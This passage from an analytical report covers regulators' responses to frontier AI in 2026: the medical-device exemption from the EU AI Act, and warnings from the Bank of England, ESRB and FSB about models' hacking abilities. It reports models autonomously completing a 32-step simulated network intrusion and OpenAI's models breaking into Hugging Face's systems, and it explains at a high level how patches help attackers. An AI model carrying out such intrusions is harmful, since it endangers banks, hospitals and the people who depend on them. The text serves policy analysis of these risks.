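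Medical devices may end up outside most of the Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the Omnibus kept them in the high-risk group and left the overlap with device law for a separate reform. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed a reform that would apply very few of the Act's provisions to devices. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, argues that this would not be deregulation, because makers would still have to comply with device law, which already covers safety and testing.

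Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such tests, but a company that judges its own diagnostic software has an obvious reason to be lenient. Unlike the delay in the standards, the exemption is a deliberate choice, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments turned away from catastrophic risks to concentrate on AI in medicine.

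### Frontier AI as a danger to the financial system

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has said the Bank has worked on frontier AI and hacking ever since. In May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, told firms that frontier models' hacking abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost.

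The authorities wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws faster, monitor their suppliers' software and consider automated defences. They added that the statement introduced no new expectations. Firms already had a duty to be able to withstand disruption, and the authorities were warning that it could now be worse.

Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, set out evidence on AI cyberattacks for the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July. Frontier models had planned and carried out attacks on their own in test environments, but he cautioned that this did not show they could reliably break into well-defended real targets. Other evidence suggested that they struggled to stay hidden and keep working under real conditions. Developers had restricted access to the strongest models, and so far people seemed to have used them mainly for defence.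 Anthropic had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by late May.

Bailey did not expect these limits to last. One of them looked weaker that same month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, although a large bank may well be harder to break into.

He also described a danger that could arise without an attack. If AI finds thousands of flaws, banks and their suppliers will have to install far more fixes, much faster, and each fix can break something. A hurried repair to software that many banks share could stop payments across the country. The Bank therefore expects its stress tests to put more weight on several firms failing together. It is also considering whether important services need a stand-in that could provide a minimum level of service, or a way to rebuild their systems from nothing in an isolated environment.

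The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, was more alarmed. It raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026) by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. In July, the ESRB concluded in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the risk had risen structurally and that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists".

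The ESRB cites a simulated attack on a company network that the UK AI Security Institute built. It has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, and the latest ones completed all of it. Their developers had trained them to write good code rather than to hack, so the ESRB expected models trained for hacking to do even better.

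The ESRB thought attackers would have the advantage in the short to medium term, largely because banks would have less time to install fixes. When a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Banks used to have weeks before a usable attack spread, and the ESRB expected that to shrink to hours. Banks can't install every fix immediately because they have to test changes to systems that must never stop. In the longer run, the ESRB expected the same models to improve defences.

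European banks' access to the best defensive tools also depended on foreign decisions. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic suspended access for all customers, including institutions that had been using the models to find their own weaknesses. Restricting a dangerous model can therefore leave some defenders worse off, at least for a while.

The concern spread to the FSB, which coordinates financial regulation worldwide and which Bailey also chairs. On 31 August, FSB (2026) published his letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. He called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" raised by frontier AI, and asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority", as the FSB summarised it. The campaigners of 2023 had also wanted governments to oversee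 release decisions. A financial supervisor can make a bank prepare for an attack, but it generally can't tell an AI company when to release a model, so Bailey had to ask ministers.

By then, several international financial bodies shared the governor's concern. The FSB had consulted in June on twelve sound practices for AI in finance, one of which drew on early lessons from frontier models. But Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes the twelve as practices firms "can consider adopting". A G7 group on cyber risk, co-chaired by the Bank of England and the US Treasury, planned to speed up and expand its work on AI. *When machines attack* (2026), a September paper in a series from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes frontier models as a "game changer" for cyber threats.

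These authorities are mostly worried about misuse, and none of the documents above is about human extinction. But a collapse of payments or a run on several banks could easily cause $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Financial supervisors now treat such risks from frontier AI as their responsibility. Attention in finance therefore moved from everyday models towards the most capable ones, the opposite of the shift described in the popular version of the claim.

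### Hospitals and biological misuse

Hospitals, too, have less time to install a software fix before attackers exploit the flaw. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Many hospital machines run old software, and staff can't always take a scanner out of service to update it. Hospitals that couldn't update within two months would be at serious risk if attackers needed only hours.

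Health regulators already have some power here. Since March 2023, American law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to show the FDA, before it authorises a device, how they will find and fix security flaws. This requirement covers attacks by AI as well as by people. But it predates the first public warnings, so it shows less clearly than the bank supervisors' statements do that officials in the sector have taken up frontier AI as a danger in its own right.

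Medical regulation is even less suited to addressing biological misuse of AI. The FDA's authority over a device depends on its intended medical use, so its device rules don't cover a general-purpose model that nobody sells for diagnosis or treatment, even if the model could help someone make a pathogen. Health authorities have focused on biological materials instead. Since 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services has asked companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and it broadened that guidance in October 2023. The WHO included AI among the new technologies in its updated laboratory security guidance in 2024.

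AI companies and bodies such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute do most of the testing of the models themselves. Screening DNA orders can still stop someone who has obtained a recipe from a model, if they need to buy the DNA and the supplier does the screening. The American guidance is voluntary, so suppliers can choose not to screen.
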